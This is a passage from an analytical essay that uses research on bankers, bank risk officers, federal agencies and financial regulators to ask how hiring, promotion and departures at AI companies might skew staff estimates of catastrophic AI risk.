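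The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the Frankfurt results. A person may selfishly keep money that someone trusted them with but not lie about a coin toss, or the reverse. The main bank's employees also had more than ten years' experience on average, so some of the least honest recruits could have left or been dismissed before the study.

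The experiment doesn't measure socialisation directly, either. Cohn and colleagues randomly assigned who answered a few questions about work, not who spent years in the job. They found that the same kind of person can behave differently depending on which part of their life they have in mind. Staff at an AI company might likewise estimate the risk differently at work and at home. A survey could easily check this by asking half the staff about their job and the other half about their family before asking everyone to estimate the risk.

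The finding may not apply to banks in general. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, ran nearly the same experiment with 620 bankers in the Asia Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. Reminding them of work made no significant difference to how many winning coin tosses they reported. Among the Asia Pacific bankers who didn't know of the earlier research, those reminded of work reported an average of 5.3 wins out of ten, and those not reminded reported 5.2. Both groups in that region reported somewhat more wins than a fair coin should produce, so some people lied.

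The second study differed from the first in its maximum prize, which was about $140, and in the type of bank. Its participants worked at commercial banks, whereas the first study's main sample came from an investment bank. The reminder of work may also have failed in the Middle East. To check whether bankers had work on their minds, the researchers asked them to complete word puzzles, one of which could be solved with "stock" or "clock". Of the 71 people reminded of work, 47 wrote "clock" and two wrote "stock". But the researchers think the puzzle may have been a poor test there.

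The biggest problem was getting banks to take part. Rahwan and colleagues approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019). Many institutions worried about adverse findings, so the researchers expect that only banks with a sound culture volunteered. Cohn and his co-authors made much the same point in their reply.

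This is non-response bias among employers, and it would affect the staff survey of AI companies proposed earlier. A company that lets outsiders question its employees about catastrophe probably expects answers it would find acceptable. If two of ten companies agreed, even a 100% response rate from their staff would provide little evidence about the other eight.

### How contests for top posts favour overconfident managers

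The evidence so far concerns middle managers and new recruits, but the people at the top decide how much risk a bank takes. In a 2008 paper, *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance*, the economists Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor used a mathematical model to show how promotion can favour people who underestimate risk, even when the board is trying to choose the most able candidate.

In the model, directors can't observe ability, so they judge managers by their results, which depend on ability, luck and the riskiness of the projects each manager chose. Overconfident managers underestimate risk and therefore choose riskier projects, which produce more big failures and more big successes. The top job goes to the manager with the best result, and when many managers compete, that manager is likely to be an overconfident one.

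A simple example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a bank has 100 cautious managers, who each earn a certain 5%, and 100 bold ones, who earn 20% or lose 15% with equal chance. The bold managers are worse for the bank, because on average they earn

½ × 20 + ½ × (−15) = 2.5%.

But about 50 of the bold managers will earn 20% in any one year, and no cautious manager can match that. If the bank promotes the 50 managers with the best results, on average about 48 of them will be bold. The average is below 50 because cautious managers fill the remaining places in years when fewer than 50 bold managers earn 20%.

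Suppose the cautious managers know the chance of a loss is 50%, while the bold ones think it is 20%. Given that belief, a bold manager expects to earn 13%, so choosing the gamble is sensible. The average estimate of the chance of a loss is 35% across all 200 managers and 20% among the 50 winners. Promoting the winners has moved power to the people with the lowest estimates without changing the bank's average.

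If the bank also dismisses the 50 managers with the worst results, it loses only bold ones, and the average among the remaining 150 rises to 40%. A survey of all the remaining managers would show that they had become more careful on average, while the bank was giving its top posts to the people who saw the least danger.

Unlike in this example, house prices before 2008 rose for years nearly everywhere, so bold managers could all win at once and keep winning. Suppose a bold strategy earns 7% in 19 years out of 20 and loses 60% in the other, for an average of 3.65%, while a cautious strategy earns 5% every year. The bold strategy has a 60% chance of going ten years without a loss, and throughout those years the bold managers will win every contest. Their steady returns will even look safe to directors who measure risk by how much past results have varied.

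In Goel and Thakor's model, some overconfidence in a chief executive helps shareholders, because a chief executive who dislikes risk may otherwise turn down projects that would benefit them. Too much leads to bad investments and too little effort spent gathering information, so the board dismisses chief executives with too little or too much overconfidence. But Goel and Thakor judge overconfidence by its effect on the value of the firm. When a bank fails, depositors and taxpayers can lose too, so the amount that suits shareholders may be too much for everyone else.

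None of the studies of bankers above tests this theory. A test would need managers' estimates of risk from before they competed for promotion. Jackson and colleagues' study of bank management teams recorded the executives' backgrounds but not their beliefs.

### Two risk managers who lost their posts

Two bank risk managers became well known after losing their posts. One was Paul Moore, head of regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank that needed rescuing in 2008. James Crosby, the chief executive, dismissed him in 2004. In evidence that a House of Commons committee published in February 2009, Moore wrote that he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its controls had not kept up with its sales culture. He said that his replacement had a background in sales and had never managed risk.

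HBOS said it had let Moore go in a reorganisation. The accounting firm KPMG had investigated his claims at the time and, according to the bank, found no merit in them. Moore didn't accept that KPMG, which was also the bank's auditor, was independent. Crosby also rejected the allegations, but he resigned as deputy chairman of Britain's financial regulator the day after the committee published them.

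A parliamentary commission that investigated the failure of HBOS reported in 2013 that the bank's central risk staff had low status compared with the divisions they were meant to check, which fits Moore's account. But the commission traced most of the damage to reckless lending to businesses, especially on property, while much of Moore's work concerned how the bank sold products to ordinary customers. He may have been right about the culture without having seen the particular loans that would cause the bank to fail, so any claim that HBOS would have survived if he had stayed is a guess.

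Madelyn Antoncic was chief risk officer at Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose collapse in September 2008 turned the financial crisis into a panic. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that she had warned against taking on too much risk as the firm tried to keep up with its rivals. In 2007 Lehman moved her to a job dealing with government and regulators, and gave her post to the chief financial officer.

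Lehman's defenders can cite the report by Anton Valukas, whom the bankruptcy court appointed to examine the collapse. He found that the firm repeatedly exceeded its own risk limits, but that its managers treated those limits as guidelines they could change. He considered the decisions to take more risk business judgements that gave creditors no good grounds to sue the executives. Lehman also didn't fire Antoncic but moved her to another post, as firms sometimes do with senior staff.

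Each bank removed someone who was worried about risk from a post where they could challenge decisions, much as OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry away from preparing for catastrophic risks. It is harder to establish whether the banks removed Moore and Antoncic because of their warnings, since people who clash with their bosses over risk often clash with them over other things too.

Both stories are also famous because the banks collapsed. Suppose 100 banks each have a one in five chance of replacing their chief risk officer before a crisis, regardless of what that officer has said, and ten of the banks fail. On average, two of the failed banks will have replaced their risk officer. Investigators will find those two cases, but nobody will look for the 18 officers replaced at banks that survived, some of whom may have given warnings that turned out to be wrong. A fair test would list all chief risk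 officers in, say, 2004, record what each had warned about, and compare how long the worried and the relaxed ones kept their posts.

### How far the comparison with AI companies holds

AI companies share several of the conditions that made these effects plausible in banks. They are growing fast, many of their staff hold shares or options that rise in value with the company, and they fear losing ground to competitors. Promotion may also work similarly. A researcher who makes a model more capable can show results within months, while one who prevents a disaster may have nothing to show. If a catastrophe is possible but hasn't happened, every year so far has been like one of the 19 good years in the example.

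The people who join banks and AI companies may differ more. Future bankers in Frankfurt cared more about income than their classmates did, whereas many recruits to AI safety say they came because of the danger. The finance studies make selection at entry plausible, but they can't show whether it raises or lowers the average belief about risk at OpenAI or Anthropic. A person's honesty in a coin-tossing game also isn't evidence of whether they expect AI to kill everyone.

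The method used in the study of bankers' homes could not show whether AI researchers expect extinction. A manager who foresaw the housing crash could end up richer by selling a second home. But an AI researcher who sees a 20% chance that everyone will die, and expects her shares to triple otherwise, should keep the shares, because money would be useless to her if everyone died. A colleague who expects the same gain but sees no danger should keep his too. What they do with their savings could reveal their beliefs about smaller disasters, such as an accident that bankrupts the company, but not about extinction, which they disagree about most.

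The largest difference between banks and AI companies is that banks could check their beliefs against prices, and by 2009 the losses had shown which people had been too optimistic about housing. But one crash is limited evidence. Cheng and colleagues accept that someone who had sensibly weighed everything known in 2005 might still have missed the bubble, so a person who turned out to be wrong wasn't necessarily biased.

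Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe have even less of a record to check them against. If a company's worried staff leave, ten years without a catastrophe would be probable at a risk of 1%, and could easily happen at a risk of 20%. Outsiders can therefore learn that a company has selected for calm or anxious people without learning which group is right. Companies could at least score their staff's forecasts on questions that will be settled soon, such as when a model will pass a particular test or how many serious security incidents there will be in the next year. A good record on those questions would be a reason to listen to someone about the risk of catastrophe, though it wouldn't prove them right.

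## Regulatory agencies: committed staff, political turnover and moves to industry

The effects of disagreement between staff and leaders are easier to see in government agencies than in banks, because elections bring new leaders to US federal agencies on known dates while most staff stay. Pay also depends little on results, so other motives have more influence over who joins and who leaves. Selection can fill an agency with people who share its aims, people who oppose them, or both.

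### Why an agency might want biased staff

Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, asked what kind of person makes a good official when pay can't reward good work. In his mathematical model, an official decides whether a client gets a benefit, such as an operation, a visa or freedom from a tax audit. Deciding accurately takes effort, and how much effort the official makes depends partly on how they feel about the client.

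Sympathy for clients helps only if clients want accurate decisions. Let g₁ be what a deserving client gains from getting the benefit, and g₀ what an undeserving client gains from a refusal. Someone later corrects a share c₁ of wrongful refusals and a share c₀ of wrongful approvals. In the working-paper version, *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004), sympathetic officials have more reason to be careful when

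g₁(1 − c₁) + g₀(1 − c₀) > 0.

If the sum is negative, accuracy hurts clients on balance, so officials who dislike those clients have more reason to be careful. The table uses invented gains and assumes that nobody corrects wrongful approvals.

| Benefit | g₁ | g₀ | Wrongful refusals corrected | Sum | Who is more careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery | 10 | 10 | None | 20 | Sympathetic officials |
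| Freedom from a tax audit | 2 | −10 | None | −8 | Hostile officials |
| Freedom from a traffic fine | 5 | −5 | None | 0 | No difference |
| The same, with appeals | 5 | −5 | Half | −2.5 | Hostile officials |

A patient who doesn't need heart surgery is better off without it, whereas a tax cheat wants to avoid an audit. Drivers who can appeal fines prefer careless police, because they can contest wrongful fines and keep quiet when they escape a fine they deserved.

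The working paper cites a 1964 survey in which 83% of social workers considered service to clients important, while 9% said the same about obligations to taxpayers or the general public. It contrasts them with police officers, whom researchers have often described as suspicious, though mostly from observation rather than statistics. Neither the survey nor the observations show what recruits were like before they started. Prendergast accepts that the job may shape people's attitudes, but points to studies in which social workers less committed to their clients were more likely to leave.

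AI companies may also benefit from bias in some roles. A product team usually wants permission to release its model whether or not it is safe, so the company might want skeptical people to test the model. A safety team that is more worried than the chief executive could then help the company, even if the chief executive's estimate of the risk is correct.

### Why the best and worst candidates may both apply

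In the second part of the model, the agency can't see what motivates applicants, so it picks among them at random. Candidates care what happens to clients even if someone else gets the job, so they compare what they would do in the job with what another recruit would do.

Suppose a welfare office wants strict officials but pays $5,000 a year less than similar employers. For a strict candidate, the chance to stop claims that a typical official would approve might be worth $12,000 a year. For a candidate who thinks the rules are cruel, the chance to approve claims that a typical official would reject might be worth just as much. A candidate who doesn't care either way has no reason to accept the lower pay. The office therefore gets applications from the people it most wants and the people it least wants, but not from those in between.

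This kind of selection can widen the spread of beliefs, whereas Schneider expected selection to narrow it. In the earlier example, candidates for an AI company had risk beliefs with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 points. If only the 32% of candidates with beliefs below 5% or above 15% applied, the applicants' mean would still be 10%, but their standard deviation would be 7.9 points. An AI regulator might attract such a mixture if some applicants wanted to stop dangerous systems and others wanted to keep the rules light.

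People with strong views will accept lower pay only for a job that lets them act on those views. The working paper describes this selection as unlikely at the Department of Motor Vehicles, where staff mostly stamp documents. High enough pay also removes the selection, because everyone applies and recruits become a random sample. AI companies pay so well that beliefs may have less influence on who applies than they would at a modestly paid agency.

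Higher pay can reduce average effort if it attracts people who only want the money. Whether it does depends on the mix of people it attracts. The working paper lists this result among its main findings, but the abstract of Prendergast's published article doesn't.

The model also implies that pacifists should find the army attractive in wartime, because they would kill fewer people than whoever took their place. The working paper acknowledges that this argument fails for people who object to being involved at all. The case for worried people joining AI companies has the same form. It may persuade someone who compares themselves with a likely replacement, but not someone equally worried who would feel complicit, so people who agree about the risk may make different choices about joining.

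### Discretion as a substitute for pay

Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, modelled what keeps people in government after they join. In the model, officials are either "zealots", who care about policy, or "slackers", who care only about pay. Officials can learn specialist skills that are worth little elsewhere, and can later leave for a better-paid job. The legislature can't pay them for learning, but it can give them more discretion, meaning a wider range of policies to choose from.

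Slackers never bother to learn and always leave. A zealot who has become an expert stays if

V − [zX + (1 − z)N] > w − r.

She values the policy she would make at V, the policy an expert successor would make at X, and the policy an untrained successor would make at N. The chance that her successor would be a zealot is z, and a zealot would become an expert. The outside job pays w and the government pays r.

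Suppose V is worth $100,000 to her, X $70,000 and N $30,000, and the outside job pays $45,000 more. If a fifth of potential successors are zealots, staying is worth $62,000 to her, so she stays. If four fifths are zealots, staying is worth only $38,000, so she leaves. If the legislature cut her discretion enough to reduce V to $75,000, she would leave even if only a fifth were zealots.

In this model, a committed expert can leave more easily when the share of zealots is high, because another zealot will probably take over from her. This is almost the opposite of evaporative cooling, in which people leave because they no longer fit in, according to Schneider and Yudkowsky. Under the model, a worried researcher at Anthropic might feel freer to leave than an equally worried one at OpenAI, if she expects Anthropic to replace her with someone careful.

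Job security matters because learning takes effort now and benefits an official only if she is still in the job later. The safer her job, the more effort a zealot, meaning an official who cares about policy, will put into learning. If officials expect to lose their jobs soon, none of them will become experts. Neutral officials have no reason to learn, so the legislature can get only experts who care about policy or no experts at all.

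This theoretical result depends on the legislature being unable to reward expertise with money. An AI company can, so it can keep skilled people who don't care about its mission. AI safety skills are also useful at several employers, unlike knowledge of one agency's procedures. But under the model, a company that takes influence away from committed staff gives them a reason to leave that colleagues who work only for pay don't have. This could apply to a safety team or to engineers committed to building AI faster.

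### Who leaves when the president changes

A new president brings in new agency heads and may reverse policies that career officials spent years developing. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, tested whether these changes make career staff leave. They used the personnel records of about 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011, excluding political appointees, civilian staff of the armed services and some sensitive jobs. They controlled for age, education, occupation, agency, length of service and local unemployment.

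| Group | Average share leaving each year | Extra departures in a new administration's first year |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors | 5.5% | 0.2 points |
| Senior career executives | 8.0% | 1.6 points |

A presidential transition raises the departure rate of senior executives by about a fifth, or around 110 extra departures. These executives work closely with the president's appointees, so they have the most influence to lose. Below supervisor level, the effect was small or absent.

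Departures were also somewhat higher in liberal agencies under Republican presidents and in conservative agencies under Democratic ones. According to the study's abstract, political factors raised turnover among senior civil servants by 30.9% in some agencies during an administration's first three years. On a base of 8% a year, that would be about 2.5 percentage points a year.

Bolton and colleagues used experts' ratings of each agency's ideology and did not measure the views of individual employees. The additional employees who left may have disagreed with the president more than those who stayed, or a hostile new boss may have driven out people of all views, as friction may have done in Jackson's bank management teams.

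Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, came closer to measuring individual views. They linked federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations and found the party affiliation of almost two million employees, about two thirds of those they looked for. Political appointees were 49 percentage points more likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president than under a Republican one. Career civil servants were only 0.2 points less likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president.

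The two studies' findings can both be true, because the extra departures Bolton found were too few to change the party balance much. If senior executives were evenly split and the extra 1.6% who left all belonged to one party, that party's share would fall by about 0.8 percentage points. Spenkuch and colleagues' estimate for senior career executives has a margin of error of about that size, so they could easily have missed a drop that small. The party balance could also stay stable despite partisan departures if recruits from the same party replaced those who left.

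Job protection probably explains part of the contrast between appointees and career staff. A president can remove appointees at any time, while career officials generally have strong protection after a probationary period. But presidents also choose appointees for their politics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of protection.

In an earlier version of their paper, Spenkuch and colleagues found that Democrats were the largest political group among civil servants, and that their share was larger in senior posts. Measurable differences between employees explained most of the partisan gap in career progress. An organisation's senior staff can therefore differ politically from its junior staff without anyone promoting people for their politics. Samuel Marks said that senior employees at Anthropic were more concerned about AI than junior ones, and this difference may also have arisen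 without anyone being promoted for their views.

### Staying but trying less

Staff who stay under leaders they disagree with may work less well. Spenkuch and colleagues tested this with around 15,000 procurement officers, who choose and monitor government contractors. They compared each officer's contracts under a president of the officer's own party with those under a president of the other party. When the parties differed, cost overruns rose by about 1% of the contract's original value, or $10,000 on a $1 million contract, which made the average overrun about 6% larger. Complex contracts were also more likely to run late.

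The officers' workloads and types of contract didn't change noticeably with the president's party, so different assignments probably don't explain the overruns. In a separate survey, federal employees said they put in more effort and felt more committed to their organisation's mission when their party held the White House. The researchers suggest that low morale explains the overruns, though the survey didn't measure the morale of the officers on those contracts.

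Dissatisfied employees can also stay and put in less effort, a response that Hirschman's choice between leaving and arguing omits. An AI safety researcher who has lost confidence in the company's leaders could stay for years, give the same risk estimate in every survey and work less hard at making its models safe. Data on departures and average beliefs would not show this drop in effort.

### The federal departures of 2025

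Both studies end before the US government lost staff on a much larger scale. Scott Kupor, the director of its personnel office, said in November 2025 that about 317,000 employees had left that year and 68,000 had joined. The departures were about 13% of a workforce of roughly 2.4 million, around twice the usual rate in Bolton and colleagues' data.

If the leavers had been ten percentage points more likely than the stayers to be Democrats, their departure would have lowered the Democrats' share of the workforce by 1.3 points. But nobody seems to have published a study linking these departures to individual beliefs. Many people accepted an offer of several months' pay to resign, and others retired or lost their jobs when the administration cut whole programmes. We therefore can't tell from a count of departures how many people left because of political disagreement.

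Dismissals of probationary staff complicate the comparison further, because they removed recent recruits, whose views may differ from those of longer-serving colleagues.

### Do regulators go easy on future employers?

Many regulators later work for the industry they used to police, a pattern known as the revolving door. Critics fear that regulators go easy on companies that might hire them, which economists call the quid pro quo or rent-seeking hypothesis. The prospect of an industry job could also make regulators stricter, because winning difficult cases demonstrates skill, and strict, complicated rules make people who understand them more valuable. Economists call this the schooling or human capital hypothesis.

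Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, tested the two ideas with the published CVs of US federal and state banking regulators. If regulators were lenient in exchange for jobs, more of them should have moved to banks when enforcement was weak. But more moved when enforcement was intense, which fits the schooling hypothesis better. The study compared flows of staff with enforcement across states and did not measure how strict each regulator was. Another possible explanation is that banks in trouble need more people who understand the rules.

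deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, examined individuals. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, across 284 civil cases over misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the commission had generally obtained tougher outcomes, as the human capital hypothesis predicts. There was some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington, so the answer may depend on the office.

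Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that measures of US financial firms' risk fell in the quarter after the firms hired former regulators. This suggests that the firms wanted expertise, since a firm seeking protection from its regulator might be expected to take more risk. But the firms may have hired former regulators because they had already decided to become more cautious.

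Together, these studies suggest that regulators probably don't usually go easy on companies in exchange for jobs. The revolving door could still weaken an agency. If the toughest lawyers leave because law firms value them most, those who remain are less tough on average, even though the prospect of those jobs made everyone work harder. Governments that test AI systems may face the same problem. Jasmine Wang, for example, led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute before joining OpenAI.

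### Strictness is not a risk belief

These studies measured party, agency ideology, motivation, enforcement or firms' risk-taking, but none asked officials how likely they thought a disaster was. A strict regulator may expect more disasters than a lenient one, or may care more about preventing them.

Suppose an official requires a safety measure when

p × H × k > C,

where p is the chance that it would prevent a disaster, H is the harm from the disaster in dollars, C is the measure's cost, and k is how heavily the official weighs a dollar of harm against a dollar of cost. An official with p = 1% and k = 4 will make the same decision as one with p = 4% and k = 1. Records of their decisions can't tell them apart, even though one thinks the danger is four times as likely.

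Party affiliation has the same limitation. Two Democrats at an environmental agency may disagree about how dangerous a chemical is, and a Democrat and a Republican may agree about the danger but disagree about who should pay to reduce it. The federal studies therefore show how organisations select and keep people with different values or political loyalties. To apply the results to p(doom), researchers would have to ask AI staff for their estimates separately from their views on regulation and their employer.

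### What leaving costs

Officials and AI researchers also give up different things when they resign.

| | US career official | Researcher at a US AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Job protection | Usually strong after probation | Usually weak |
| Pay elsewhere | Often higher for senior specialists | Often lower, except at a rival |
| Equity | None | May lose shares or options that haven't vested |
| Warning about a danger | Federal law protects many disclosures of substantial and specific dangers | Protection varies by state and by job |

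Since January 2026, California law has protected some staff of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but it doesn't cover every disclosure. Federal officials aren't completely free to speak either, since separate rules govern the disclosure of classified information and officials can face informal retaliation even when they have a legal right to speak.

These differences affect what we can infer from someone's decision to stay. A senior official who turns down a better-paid job probably values something about government work, though it may be job security rather than the mission. An AI researcher who stays may be waiting for stock options to vest. Giving up valuable equity, as Coxon did at Anthropic, is therefore stronger evidence of disagreement than leaving government for a higher salary.

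Weak job protection also makes it riskier for AI company staff to stay and argue. Career officials can object to a policy with less fear of dismissal, and can hope that the next election will bring a more sympathetic boss. AI researchers can't count on a new chief executive within four years, but they can often do similar work at a rival. Disagreement with leaders is therefore likely to cause more departures at AI companies than in the civil service, unless unvested equity keeps people from leaving.
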